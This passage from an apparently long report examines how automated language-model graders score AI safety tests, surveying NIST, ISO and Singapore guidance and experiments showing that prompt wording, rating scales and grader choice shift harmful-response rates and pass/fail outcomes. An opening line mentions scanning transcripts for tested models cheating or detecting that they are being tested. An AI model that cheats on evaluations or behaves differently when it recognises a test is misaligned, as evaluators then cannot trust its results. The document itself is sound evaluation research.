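The guidance does cover one task close to safety grading. Evaluators sometimes use a language model to search long transcripts for cheating, or for signs that the tested model detected that it was being tested. The Network wants evaluators to validate these scanners against human labels too. A standards body could apply the same principle to safety graders.

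The Network may not do so itself for some time. Its next guidance will pay particular attention to AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools over many steps. In November 2026 the United States took up another topic the Network had left out, with NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" is short for super intelligence, the US government's current term for AI, and uplift means how much AI improves people's ability to do a task. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

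### NIST's drafts and the open question of validation

The Network built its guidance on a NIST draft, AI 800-2, and refers evaluators to it for more detail on scoring. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released the draft on 30 January 2026, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents it as preliminary, voluntary guidance. The draft is mainly for technical staff at companies that develop, deploy or test AI. Comments closed on 31 March, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version. The Network was still linking to the initial draft in July.

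AI 800-2 mainly promotes disclosure. According to *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, it asks evaluators to document their test settings, consider publishing results for individual test items as well as averages, and qualify their claims. It also describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. With transcripts and item-level verdicts, an outsider could grade the same responses with another prompt and count the disagreements, even without access to the original grader.

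The draft's treatment of statistical error is also relevant. It identifies two sources of random variation in a score: the model may answer differently next time, and the evaluator could have picked other test items. For a test with *n* items and *k* attempts at each, the variance of the average score is roughly:

variance = (variance between items + variance between attempts / *k*) / *n*

Testing more items reduces the sampling margin but doesn't change how lenient the grader is. In the data from Wan and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier flagged 3.2% of responses, about three percentage points fewer than the GPT-4o grader. Ten times as many similar responses would shrink the sampling margin around the classifier's figure from about 1.1 points to about 0.3, but the gap between the graders would stay the same. NIST warns in its draft that the analysis may not account for factors such as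 prompt format, and the same caution applies to the grader's prompt.

NIST did not plan to publish the comments it received, but several organisations released their own. Civil rights groups, in their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), supported the aim of making evaluations more valid and reproducible. The Box Commons, in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), asked for advice on evaluations used for certification, because regulators, insurers and certifiers increasingly rely on the results. Certification is the use that matters most for conformity assessment, and its higher stakes would justify stricter grading rules than an ordinary benchmark needs.

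The Princeton researchers have direct evidence that grading errors can distort results. They ran 14 models through more than 500 benchmark runs to study how reliable AI agents are. Some answer keys in τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, were wrong, so an agent that was confident and correct could be marked wrong and look overconfident. When the researchers kept only tasks with verified grading, the agents' scores for predicting their own success improved in almost every case. They asked NIST to warn evaluators that grading errors can affect such measures more than plain accuracy. These errors came from the benchmark rather than a language model, but an automated grader that rejects correct answers would have the same effect.

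The same researchers also show how useful a grader can be. They had a language model check full transcripts against set rules, such as verifying a customer's identity, and quote the evidence for each violation. The checks showed that wrong charges and refunds were the most common failure, which the final scores had hidden. Requiring quotes makes a verdict easier to check, because a reviewer can look up the passage, but it helps less with violations the grader overlooks. The researchers give no figure in their comment for how often the grader agreed with people.

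*Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by NIST staff members Keller, Steed and Bergman, lists "best practices for reliable use and validation of LLM-as-a-judge" among the field's open questions. This weakens the case for a detailed fixed method now, since NIST would be standardising something it doesn't yet know how to do well. It is a weaker objection to measuring and reporting a grader's errors, which evaluators can do without knowing the best prompt.

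Two other NIST projects favour flexibility. NIST's *Outline* for a proposed standard on AI testing puts specific methods in an appendix because they are diverse and some are immature. The August 2026 draft of AI 200-2, which NIST introduced in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own assessments. Custom assessments suit a company that wants to know whether a system works for its purposes, but they are harder to use for a common limit because two companies could measure different things and report both as accuracy.

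### ISO's testing standards

ISO is working on a document that could cover much of what the Network leaves out. TS 42119-8, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, will contain requirements and guidance for assessing the quality, including safety, of systems that turn a text prompt into a text response. It will cover methods such as red teaming, and how to analyse, interpret and document results. The public description doesn't mention graders, but a rule on validating safety graders would fit well within the document's scope.

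In mid-2026, ISO still listed the project at an early stage, although a working group had prepared a draft. The finished document will be a technical specification, which ISO uses when a subject is still developing or experts haven't reached the agreement needed for a full international standard. A certifier could test against it, but it would not by itself give a presumption of conformity with the EU's AI Act.

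Part 8 will build on ISO/IEC 23282, the planned standard on evaluating natural language processing, and on another part of the series, about red teaming. ISO/IEC 23282 could be a good place for general rules on measuring a grader's accuracy, which Part 8 could then apply to chatbots and similar systems. Both are still in development, so the committees could define accuracy and agreement the same way in each.

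An earlier part of the series, ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), or TS 42119-2, is already available. It explains how to apply an existing set of software testing standards to AI. It uses a risk-based approach, in which testers identify what could go wrong with a system and choose tests accordingly. A tester could list "the grader passes harmful answers" as a risk and plan a check for it. But the chapter on test approaches has headings for data quality, model testing and test coverage, among others, and none for grading by a language model. The specification is also meant to produce standardised test records for audits and regulatory submissions, and a grader configuration would belong in such a record.

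ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for AI management systems, leaves even more to the company. It requires an organisation to decide what to measure and which methods will give valid results, and to document how it verifies and validates its AI systems. Independent certifiers audit companies against it. An auditor could ask why a company trusts its grader and look for records that support the answer, but the standard doesn't require a particular prompt, rubric or level of agreement. Certification shows that the company has a process for managing AI, but doesn't establish that any particular test score is right.

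### Singapore's guidance and its influence

Singapore proposed TS 42119-8. According to SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems*, the proposal builds on Singapore's AI Verify toolkit and its published Starter Kit for testing applications based on language models, and aims to make test results easier to reproduce and compare. The Network also refers evaluators to the Starter Kit for advice on setting objectives, running small trials and choosing between language models and fixed rules as graders.

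Advice on objectives is relevant to how strict a grader should be. In an example that the Network links to the Starter Kit, one company might want hiring software that rarely misses a strong candidate, while another might care more about filtering out weak ones. A safety grader involves a similar trade-off between missing harms and raising false alarms. Setting a separate limit on each error would require a standards body to state which it considers worse.

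Singapore has also tested its approach on real products. In 2025 its AI Verify Foundation and media regulator, IMDA, ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired companies that used generative AI with specialist testers. One of the pilot's main lessons was to use language models as judges, but to do so carefully and calibrate them against people. The Singapore AI Safety Institute has since published advice on testing whole AI systems with a combination of fixed rules, language models and human evaluation. If Singapore's experience shapes TS 42119-8, there is a good chance it will include human validation, perhaps as a requirement.

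The table compares the documents by what they ask of graders and which kind of requirement they come closest to. All are voluntary.

| Document | Status | What it asks of graders | Closest type of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network guidance | Published July 2026 | Same grader and rubric for all models compared; human check on a representative sample; grader logs and scoring configuration kept | Validation without a minimum accuracy; fixed only within a comparison |
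| ISED post on reporting | Published as a companion to the Network guidance | Share the grader's prompt, model version and extent of human checks | Disclosure, with exceptions for dangerous details |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft, January 2026 | Document test settings; consider sharing item-level results and transcripts | Disclosure |
| ISO TS 42119-8 | In development | Not yet settled; scope includes safety and red teaming | Open |
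| ISO/IEC 23282 | In development | Not yet settled; covers evaluation of language processing | Open |
| ISO TS 42119-2 | Published November 2025 | No heading on model-based grading; general test planning and records | Documentation |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published 2023 | Company chooses methods that give valid results and documents them | Documentation of the company's own method |
| Singapore's Starter Kit | Published guidance | Weigh language models against fixed rules; start with small trials and spot checks | Advice on method and validation |

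## Experiments on the wording of grader prompts

Existing rules and guidance leave the wording of the grader prompt to the evaluator. Several research groups have measured the effect of that choice by rewording a prompt, trying to preserve its meaning, and regrading the same responses. They found that rewording can change whether a system passes a safety test, although the typical effect is much smaller than the headline figures.

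### Twelve prompts and one definition of harm

In Zhang's HarmBench experiment, one grader judged the same responses from six systems under 12 prompts, all with the same definition of harm. Six prompts instruct the grader to split a response into separate claims and call the response harmful if any claim gives usable, dangerous information. The other six call for a single overall judgement. Three prompts in each group include the safety-expert role, so there are four types of prompt with three wordings each.

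DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate was 13.3% under one grader prompt and 37.5% under another, while GPT-4.1's rate changed little, from 3.2% to 5.2%. The gap between a system's highest and lowest rate averaged 13.4 percentage points, and rewording a single type of prompt could produce a gap of 10.8 points. Deliberate design choices had less effect. Asking for an overall judgement instead of a claim-by-claim one raised the average rate from 10.7% to 13.6%, and dropping the expert role raised it from 11.4% to 12.9%. A standard that specified the grading method and the grader's role, but not the exact words, would therefore leave most of the variation.

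These gaps are between the two most extreme of the 12 prompts. Two laboratories that each picked a prompt at random would usually differ by less. Zhang's published rates imply an average difference of about 5.5 points across the six systems, and about 10.4 points for DeepSeek V3. Five systems looked more harmful on average when the grader made an overall judgement, but MiniMax M2 looked less harmful. A regulator therefore couldn't correct for a strict prompt by subtracting the same number of points from every system's rate.

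The wording of the prompt affected the ranking of the systems less than it affected their rates. Zhang compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau between prompts was 0.89. Six systems make 15 pairs, so on average slightly less than one pair switched order between two prompts. The order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4-6 depended on the prompt, but DeepSeek V3 was reliably the worst, so a buyer who wanted to avoid the worst system could have used almost any of the 12 prompts.

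### The same systems with a pass limit

A regulator who applies a limit needs the rate itself to be right. Suppose a standard allowed a harmful-response rate of at most 20%, an invented figure. The table shows how many of Zhang's 12 prompts would let each system pass. The last column uses a stricter limit of 16% to allow for sampling error, because the margin of error for a rate of 20% in 400 responses is about four points.

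| System | Lowest and highest rate | Prompts under which it passes at 20% | Prompts under which it passes at 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% to 37.5% | 3 | 2 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% to 26.6% | 8 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4-6 | 4.8% to 21.9% | 10 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% to 17.7% | 12 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% to 5.2% | 12 | 12 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% to 4.2% | 12 | 12 |

With a limit of 20%, the results for three of the six systems depend on the grader prompt. The stricter limit, a form of guard band, doesn't help, because Kimi K2.5's result then depends on the prompt as well. The choice of prompt doesn't change the result for GPT-4.1 or MiniMax M2. Wording matters most for systems near the limit, whose providers also have the most reason to care about it.

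### Do the twelve prompts ask the same thing?

If the prompts differ in meaning, some of the variation is legitimate, because a grader should give different verdicts when an evaluator asks a different question. Zhang describes the wordings as semantically equivalent but did not have other people check this. The system prompts (the general instructions to the grader), printed in the appendix, mostly support the description. For example, among the claim-by-claim prompts without an expert role, the first wording tells the grader to evaluate responses "using claim-level decomposition", and the third tells it to "decompose and evaluate" them "at the claim level". These seem to mean the same thing, yet DeepSeek V3's rate was 21.1% under the first and 35.1% under the third.

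The expert prompts are less alike. One mentions experience in assessing "potential dangers", while another describes the grader as a "content safety specialist". A content specialist might object to a page of copied song lyrics even though it isn't dangerous. This could partly explain why the second prompt gave higher rates, but it can't explain the difference between the plain prompts.

The other part of each prompt is the user message, which presents the request and the response and asks for a verdict. In all four types of prompt, the third wording gave the highest rate, or tied for it, for every system except MiniMax M2. The system prompts of the four third wordings have little in common, but their user messages may share a phrase that made the grader stricter. Zhang's appendix describes the user messages but doesn't print them, so readers can't check this. In the example with the 20%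 limit, all of the failures by GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4-6 come from third wordings. The 12 prompts may therefore behave more like two groups, one of them strict, than like 12 independent attempts at the same question.

Zhang also had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which prompt was closest to the truth. DeepSeek V3's real rate under the shared definition might be near 13%, near 37% or outside that range. Zhang concludes that such benchmarks are under-specified, which is a weaker claim than that they are inaccurate.

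### Copyright caused most of the variation

Wording mattered far more for copyright requests than for any other category. Across the 12 prompts, the harmful-response rate varied by 39.6 points for copyright requests and by at most 5.4 points for any other category.

| Category | Requests | Gap between highest and lowest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 100 | 39.6 points |
| Misinformation | 65 | 5.4 |
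| Chemical and biological | 56 | 4.3 |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 3.5 |
| Other illegal acts | 65 | 3.1 |
| General harm | 22 | 1.6 |
| Harassment | 25 | 0.0 |

Copyright requests made up a quarter of the test, so a 39.6-point gap on them can move the overall rate by about 10 points. The average rate across all six systems ranged from about 5.7% to 17.6%, so copyright requests could account for most of that gap of about 12 points.

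The definition of harm, which requires specific, actionable information, is a likely cause. It fits instructions for making a weapon, but a system that recites a chapter of a novel commits the infringement itself rather than giving someone information that enables it. The definition doesn't make clear how to grade such a response, so small differences in wording may change the grade. Zhang gives a similar explanation, that people can reasonably disagree about whether such responses are harmful.

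If this is right, a fixed prompt is the wrong remedy for most of the variation. Every laboratory would resolve the unclear cases in the same way, but the prompt's arbitrary wording would determine how. A better rubric would state how much copied text counts as a violation, and ordinary software could then measure the overlap. For the remaining categories, the choice among these 12 prompts matters little unless a system is very close to the limit. That is reassuring for tests of the most dangerous content, although the harassment figure is uninformative because the grader found no harmful responses in that category under any prompt.

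### Separating wording from noise

A grader can also change its verdict when the prompt stays the same, so an experiment on wording needs to measure how often that happens. Zhang set the temperature to 0 but did not repeat the gradings. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, did so for 25 graders (this is a different Zhang). They took 880 items with existing human labels and gave each grader every item under two differently worded instructions, and also repeated an instruction without changing it. Their measure is:

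change due to wording = agreement across two wordings − agreement on an exact repeat

For example, Claude Haiku gave a summary the same coherence score 99.8% of the time when the instruction was repeated, but 79.2% of the time when it was reworded.

Bellibatlu and colleagues excluded results where a grader agreed with itself less than 90% of the time on an exact repeat, which left 19 to 24 graders for each task.

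| Task | What the grader decides | Average loss of agreement | Clearly above 0.02 after clustering by vendor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | How well a summary holds together, from 1 to 5 | 0.181 | Yes |
| Factuality | Whether a statement is correct | 0.057 | Yes |
| Preference | Which of two responses is better | 0.045 | No |
| Relevance | Which of two passages better answers a query | 0.034 | No |

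The last column accounts for the graders not being independent. Seven of the 25 come from Alibaba, and models from one company share training data and methods. If all seven react badly to a phrase, that is closer to one piece of evidence than to seven. When Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped the graders by vendor, the uncertainty in their averages grew by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.6. Rewording still had some effect on all four tasks, but the loss clearly exceeded 0.02, the smallest they think matters in practice, only on coherence and factuality. They chose that threshold after seeing the first grader's results, so it deserves less weight than one set in advance. Most of the extra loss on coherence came from its five-point scale, and it fell to 0.074 when they merged the scores into high and low.

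*JudgeSense* prints all 20 of its instructions, and they are short enough to compare directly. One factuality instruction uses the phrase "factually correct" and another uses "accurate", and both require a yes or no answer. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody independently checked the pairs for this version, but it is hard to find a difference in wording that would justify a different answer. The losses on factuality therefore probably reflect a real weakness in the graders.

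On a yes/no task, a loss of 0.057 means that about six in 100 verdicts from a grader with little noise change when the wording changes. The overall rate of "yes" can then move by six points at most, and by less if some verdicts change in each direction. That maximum is close to the average difference of 5.5 points between pairs of Zhang's prompts. The two figures measure different things on different tasks, but together they suggest that an ordinary rewording moves a rate by a few points and that gaps of 20 points or more are unusual.

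### How noise can hide the effect of wording

Subtracting the noise has a less obvious consequence: a noisy grader can look insensitive to wording. Suppose a grader answers "yes" to an item with probability *p* under one wording and *q* under the other. Working through the probabilities of agreement gives a simple result for yes/no tasks:

expected loss of agreement = (*p* − *q*)²

If the grader always answers "yes" under the first wording and always "no" under the second, the loss is 1. If it answers "yes" 70% of the time under the first and 50% under the second, a difference of 20 percentage points, the loss is only 0.04.

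Bellibatlu and colleagues saw something like this when they ran Claude Haiku through an agent harness, software that gave it items in batches and didn't let them set the temperature. Its agreement with itself on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and the measured loss from rewording shrank from 0.206 to 0.124. The grader looked less sensitive to wording even though it had become less reliable. A standard that limited measured sensitivity to wording would also need to require a minimum agreement on exact repeats, or providers could meet the limit with an erratic grader.

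### Why the first version of JudgeSense was withdrawn

Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark after reviewers found serious faults. The team had written its 75 items into the program's code but described them as taken from existing benchmarks. In the tasks that compared two texts, the correct one always came first, so a grader that always answered "A" would get every comparison right.

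The most instructive fault was in one of the factuality prompts, which asked whether a response contained errors and told the grader to answer "no" if the response was accurate. The other prompts used "yes" for an accurate response. A grader that answered both kinds of prompt correctly therefore gave opposite answers, which the benchmark counted as inconsistency. Every grader showed nearly the same rate of flipped verdicts, which revealed the fault because real sensitivity to wording varies between graders.

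The same check would be useful for Zhang's experiment. If several graders all became stricter under the third wordings, and by similar amounts, the prompts would probably differ in meaning after all. But the main experiment used only one grader. A supplementary experiment used three and gave all the third wordings to one of them, GLM-5, so it can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the grader.

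The new version also retracts the first version's conclusion that the task mattered more than the choice of grader. That conclusion was based on three graders from one company. With 25 graders, the two mattered about equally. A standards body should likewise be careful about choosing a prompt on the basis of its stability on one company's models.

### Rewrites that people have checked

Two other groups had people check whether their rewrites kept the same meaning. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested graders that read a written safety policy and decide whether an AI agent's actions comply with it. Three annotators compared each rewritten policy with the original on six points, including the strength of its prohibitions and the exceptions it allowed. The group used a rewrite only if all three agreed that nothing had changed. It also subtracted the verdict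 flips that occurred on exact repeats.

After correction for noise, rewriting the policy changed between 1.1% and 7.6% of verdicts for four small, cheap graders. A much more capable grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no changes beyond noise. For three of the small graders, the most harmful edit was moving the policy's exceptions from the middle of the text to a section at the front, which changed up to 9.1% of verdicts. GPT-5.4-mini changed its verdict on 6.8% of exact repeats, so without the correction it would have looked like the grader most sensitive to wording, although it was the least sensitive of the four.

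Weng and colleagues deliberately included many ambiguous cases, but the effect persisted in clear ones. In one example, an agent refused a plainly illegal request, and the grader's verdict changed when the researchers moved an irrelevant exception to the front of the policy. Adding version numbers and notes about review committees to the policy changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. Standards are full of such administrative details, so a committee that specifies a grader prompt should leave them out of it. Otherwise, a routine update of the version number could change the results.

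Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, report a larger effect on ordinary quality ratings. They ran five graders on 12 datasets with an original prompt and four rewordings of it. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but handles more than two sets of verdicts. Kappa averaged 0.40 across the wordings, compared with 0.89 when they repeated a prompt exactly. Agreement was higher when the grader could check an answer against a source text (0.69) than when it rated a response's general quality (0.28).

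Subasic and colleagues' rewordings are looser than those of Weng and colleagues. One prompt uses "understandable" where another uses "clear and easy to comprehend", which is arguably a higher standard. Annotators gave the pairs of prompts an average score of 76 out of 100 for describing the same task. But when ten people rated responses under the different wordings, their kappa was 0.80. People evidently understood the prompts in much the same way, so changes in meaning are unlikely to explain all of the automated graders' disagreement.

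Neither group found a style of prompt that works well everywhere. Subasic and colleagues found that none of the features they examined, such as giving the grader a role or specifying the output, consistently improved agreement across models. Weng and colleagues found that different graders changed their verdicts on largely different items. GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive of the small graders with one safety policy and the most sensitive with another. Evaluators would therefore have to test a prompt with the grader and the policy they intend to use.

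### Why high correlation can hide a change in level

Some researchers have concluded that the wording of a grader prompt matters little because scores from different prompts correlate. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o score responses from 0 (safe) to 1 (as harmful as possible), then score them again with a reworded prompt. The two sets of scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.91 when the grader saw only the tested model's final answer, 0.58 when it saw only the model's reasoning, and 0.67 when it saw both. The paper describes this as consistent behaviour across prompts.

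The lower figures are not especially high, but even a perfect correlation would not settle the main question. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and it stays the same if every score in one set rises by the same amount. Suppose a grader gives five responses scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, and a reworded prompt adds 0.2 to each. The correlation is exactly 1, but if the evaluator counts scores of 0.5 and above as harmful, the harmful-response rate rises from 20% to 80%. Hu and colleagues report no average scores or harmful-response rates for the two prompts, so such a shift would not show in their results.

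Zhang's data contain a real example. The table gives the harmful-response rates under two wordings of the claim-by-claim prompt with an expert role.

| System | Second wording | Third wording |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| GLM-5 | 8.3% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4-6 | 4.8% | 18.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 12.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.5% | 4.2% |
| Average | 5.7% | 15.8% |

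The second and third wordings rank the systems identically, and their rates have a correlation of 0.96, but the average rate is nearly three times as high under the third. With a limit of 20%, every system passes under the second wording, while DeepSeek V3 and GLM-5 fail under the third.

Other studies show the same pattern. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), which used graders to rank solutions to research-level mathematics problems, found correlations above 0.9 between different prompts but noted that the prompts "change score scales", which is fine for picking the best solution. Weng and colleagues found rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.94 for original and rewritten safety policies, while 2.9% to 7.4% of items switched between pass and fail. For this reason, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of graders in medicine, recommends interpreting correlation and agreement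 separately. Correlation is good evidence that a grader can rank systems, but for conformity assessment an evaluator should also report the rate under each prompt and the number of verdicts that changed.

### Graders may not follow the definition they receive

Fixing the wording of a prompt is only useful if the grader acts on it. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) changed the definition of "unsafe" in the prompts given to 13 graders, including three designed specifically for safety. They mainly had the graders classify users' requests, but found a consistent pattern when they included responses.

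The researchers first removed the definition. Accuracy changed by no more than roughly two percentage points, which suggests that the graders were mostly relying on what they had learned about safety in training. This would be harmless if everyone agreed with that view of safety, so the researchers then tried two definitions that departed from it. One classed any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. The other classed any mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, even a neutral request for information. On a set of 779 prompts in four languages, the graders should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts to follow the new definitions, but they changed only about 5%.

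The graders understood the instructions. When Alloula and colleagues replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed all mention of safety, the graders changed more than twice as many verdicts, though still fewer than they should have. Most also handled an absurd rule that only ball sports were unsafe. The difficulty seems to arise when a definition conflicts with what a model has learned to classify as unsafe.

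Weng and colleagues' results seem to contradict this. When they replaced a strict safety policy with a lenient one, their graders changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe. But the two policies covered the same risks and differed only in how serious a violation had to be to count as unsafe. Both definitions that Alloula and colleagues tried conflicted with ordinary ideas of safety: one allowed any mention of self-harm, and the other prohibited even neutral information. New wording may change how strictly graders apply a familiar rule but be less likely to make them call a plainly harmless request unsafe or a worrying one safe. This explanation is tentative because the graders and test material also differed between the studies.

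It would also help explain Zhang's results. A model probably strongly favors one verdict on instructions for chemical weapons, where wording made little difference. Its preference is likely to be weaker for paraphrased song lyrics, so the prompt can influence the verdict more.

For a standards body, the risk is greatest where its definition differs from the usual one. A standard for a mental health service might allow frank discussion of self-harm that a general chatbot should avoid. A grader given that definition word for word could still fail many of the permitted responses. Every laboratory that used the grader would get similar results, and all of them would be applying the safety policy of the company that trained it. A committee could check for this by collecting responses that pass under one definition and fail under the other, and measuring how often the grader follows the standard.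 Neutral labels such as "1" and "2" might also help.

### What a fixed prompt would and would not cure

A fixed prompt would remove one source of disagreement between laboratories. If they all used the same grader model on the same responses, the differences that Zhang found would disappear, apart from noise. A fixed prompt would also stop providers from trying several wordings and picking the most favourable. A provider that tried three of Zhang's 12 prompts, chosen at random, would have a 62% chance of finding at least one under which DeepSeek V3 passed the 20% limit.

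To achieve this, the standard would have to fix the full text of the prompt, including the user message and the order of the clauses, as well as the way software reads the verdict. Fixing only the definition of harm is not enough, since all 12 of Zhang's prompts used the same definition. The prompt would also need to be retested whenever the grader model changed, because wording that is stable with one model may not be with another.

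A fixed prompt would not make the result correct. If a committee had adopted one of Zhang's wordings, every laboratory might have agreed that DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate was 13.3% or 37.5%, depending on the wording chosen, but neither figure would have been checked against human labels. Agreement between laboratories could make a wrong figure look more trustworthy. Fixing the prompt also would not settle what counts as a copyright violation, or make a grader follow a definition that conflicts with its training. Those problems call for a clearer rubric and a comparison with human verdicts.

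A standard could also require several fixed prompts instead of one. Zhang suggests that benchmarks report the range of results across wordings, which would let an assessor see when a pass depends on the prompt. The evaluator could also combine the verdicts. Subasic and colleagues found that combining them selectively gave 86% of the improvement in stability from using all five of their prompts, at about twice the cost of a single prompt instead of five times. With Zhang's 12 prompts, the median rate is about 26% for DeepSeek V3, 14% for GLM-5 and 15% for Claude Sonnet 4-6, so only DeepSeek V3 would fail the 20% limit. One odd phrase affects the median less, but the median still depends on which prompts the committee includes, and it will be too lenient if most of them are.

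## Experiments on rating scales, output formats and grader models

Besides wording the prompt, an evaluator chooses a rating scale, an output format and a grader model. Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared many combinations of these choices in October 2026. Both sides of the argument about standards can use their results. On average, the graders came close to human ratings. But one scale made harmless sentences look toxic, and graders with the same accuracy differed widely in leniency.

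### How close graders came to human ratings

Vaugrante and Hagendorff had the AI model Grok 4.1 write sentences of varying sentiment (how positive or negative they are) and toxicity for two rating tasks. Ten people rated each sentiment sentence and 15 rated each toxicity sentence, all on a scale from 1 to 7. The 120 graders, which differed in model, scale and prompt detail, then rated 501 sentiment and 521 toxicity sentences. The researchers converted the graders' scores to the 1-to-7 scale and compared each with the sentence's average human rating.

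The graders' average scores differed from people's by only 0.11 points. This figure measures bias, in which opposite errors cancel out, so a grader that rates one sentence a point too high and another a point too low has no bias. On individual sentences, graders were off by an average of 0.37 points for sentiment and 0.61 for toxicity. A standard that limits a system's average toxicity depends mainly on low bias, while one that counts responses above a cutoff also depends on accurate individual scores.

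People also found toxicity harder to rate than sentiment. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect, was 0.68 for toxicity and 0.86 for sentiment. Perspective and Detoxify, two widely used older toxicity filters, did much worse than the language models. They rated the sentences 0.82 and 1.03 points too low, while the language models' toxicity bias averaged 0.16 points in either direction. The researchers left out the most toxic sentences to protect the annotators, so the experiment is less informative about the worst content.

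### How a scale changes a verdict

With the model and prompt detail held constant, changing the rating scale shifted measured toxicity by up to 0.93 points, and most of the variation came from one scale.

| Scale | Average toxicity bias, ignoring direction | Graders off by more than 0.2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.13 | 20% |
| −3 to 3 | 0.31 | 73% |
| 0 to 1 | 0.10 | 13% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.11 | 20% |

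Without the −3 to 3 scale, the largest shift falls to 0.29 points and the average shift from 0.19 to 0.07. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's likely explanation is the meaning of zero. On this scale a harmless sentence should get −3, but zero suggests "neutral", so a grader may give a harmless sentence 0. The conversion to the 1-to-7 scale makes this a large error:

converted score = 1 + 6 × (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

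A zero on the −3 to 3 scale becomes a 4 on the 1-to-7 scale, which the human annotators' instructions describe as "moderately toxic". If a grader gave a zero to one harmless sentence in ten, the average would rise by 0.3 points. The sentiment results support the explanation, because zero does mean neutral for sentiment, and there the −3 to 3 scale caused no more bias than the 1-to-7 scale. Detailed prompts that described each point on the scale also helped. Across all scales, 45% of toxicity graders with a minimal prompt were off by more than 0.2 points, compared with 15% of those with a detailed prompt.

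Graders also tend to give familiar numbers. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) tested some unusual ranges. On an ordinary five-point scale, the grader gave the maximum in 78.9% of evaluations. When the range ran from 6.2 to 7.2, its most common score was 7.0, which it gave 58.5% of the time. Converted to a 1-to-5 scale, 7.0 is only 4.2, so a response that might have received a 5 on the ordinary scale loses almost a point. No standard would use such a range, but the same thing could happen whenever the top of a scale isn't a number that graders tend to give.

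Fine rating scales distinguish fewer levels than they offer because graders' scores bunch together. In *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026), three graders scored 15,406 chatbot responses in several formats. On a scale from 0 to 100, the graders used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible scores, and between 75% and 99.6% of their scores were multiples of five. Gondara and colleagues calculate a scale's effective number of levels from the chance that two random responses get the same score. If that chance is 10%, the scale distinguishes responses about as well as ten equally used levels would. By two versions of this measure, the 0-to-100 scale had between 7 and 12 effective levels, and the 1-to-5 scale had between 3 and 4.

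Bunching makes the exact wording of a cutoff important. If nearly all scores are multiples of five, moving the cutoff from 71 to 75 changes almost nothing, but moving it from 70 to 71 reclassifies every response with a 70. A cutoff of "above 70" could therefore produce a very different harmful-response rate from "70 or above". Where scores bunch can also vary. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) notes that several studies found graders avoiding the extremes, unlike the grader that gave top marks 78.9% of the time. Evaluators should look at the distribution of scores before setting a cutoff.

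A grader may also give inconsistent judgements in different formats. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5, but answered "no" when asked whether they were similar. The researchers traced the internal connections that carry the judgement in five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They found a shared part that forms the judgement whatever the format, and separate parts near the output that turn it into a number or a word. Much of the inconsistency appears to arise in these later parts. If so, a grader that looks unreliable in one format may still have judged the response well. The models had only 7 to 27 billion parameters, so the finding may not apply to the strongest graders.

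### Why two studies favour different scales

Vaugrante and Hagendorff's graders did best on the two finest scales, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that models agreed most with people on a scale from 0 to 5. In that study, twelve graduate students and six models rated the same 150 items on three scales. The items came from six existing tests, including tests of toxicity, moral choices and summaries.

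Li and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls when one rater's scores are consistently higher than another's. For two raters and *n* items, the formula is:

ICC = (I − E) / (I + E + 2(R − E)/n)

Here, I is the variation between items, R is the variation between the raters' averages, and E is the remaining disagreement. In the earlier example, where each of the five scores rises by 0.2, the correlation is 1 but the ICC is 0.62.

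| Scale | Agreement between models and people (ICC) | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

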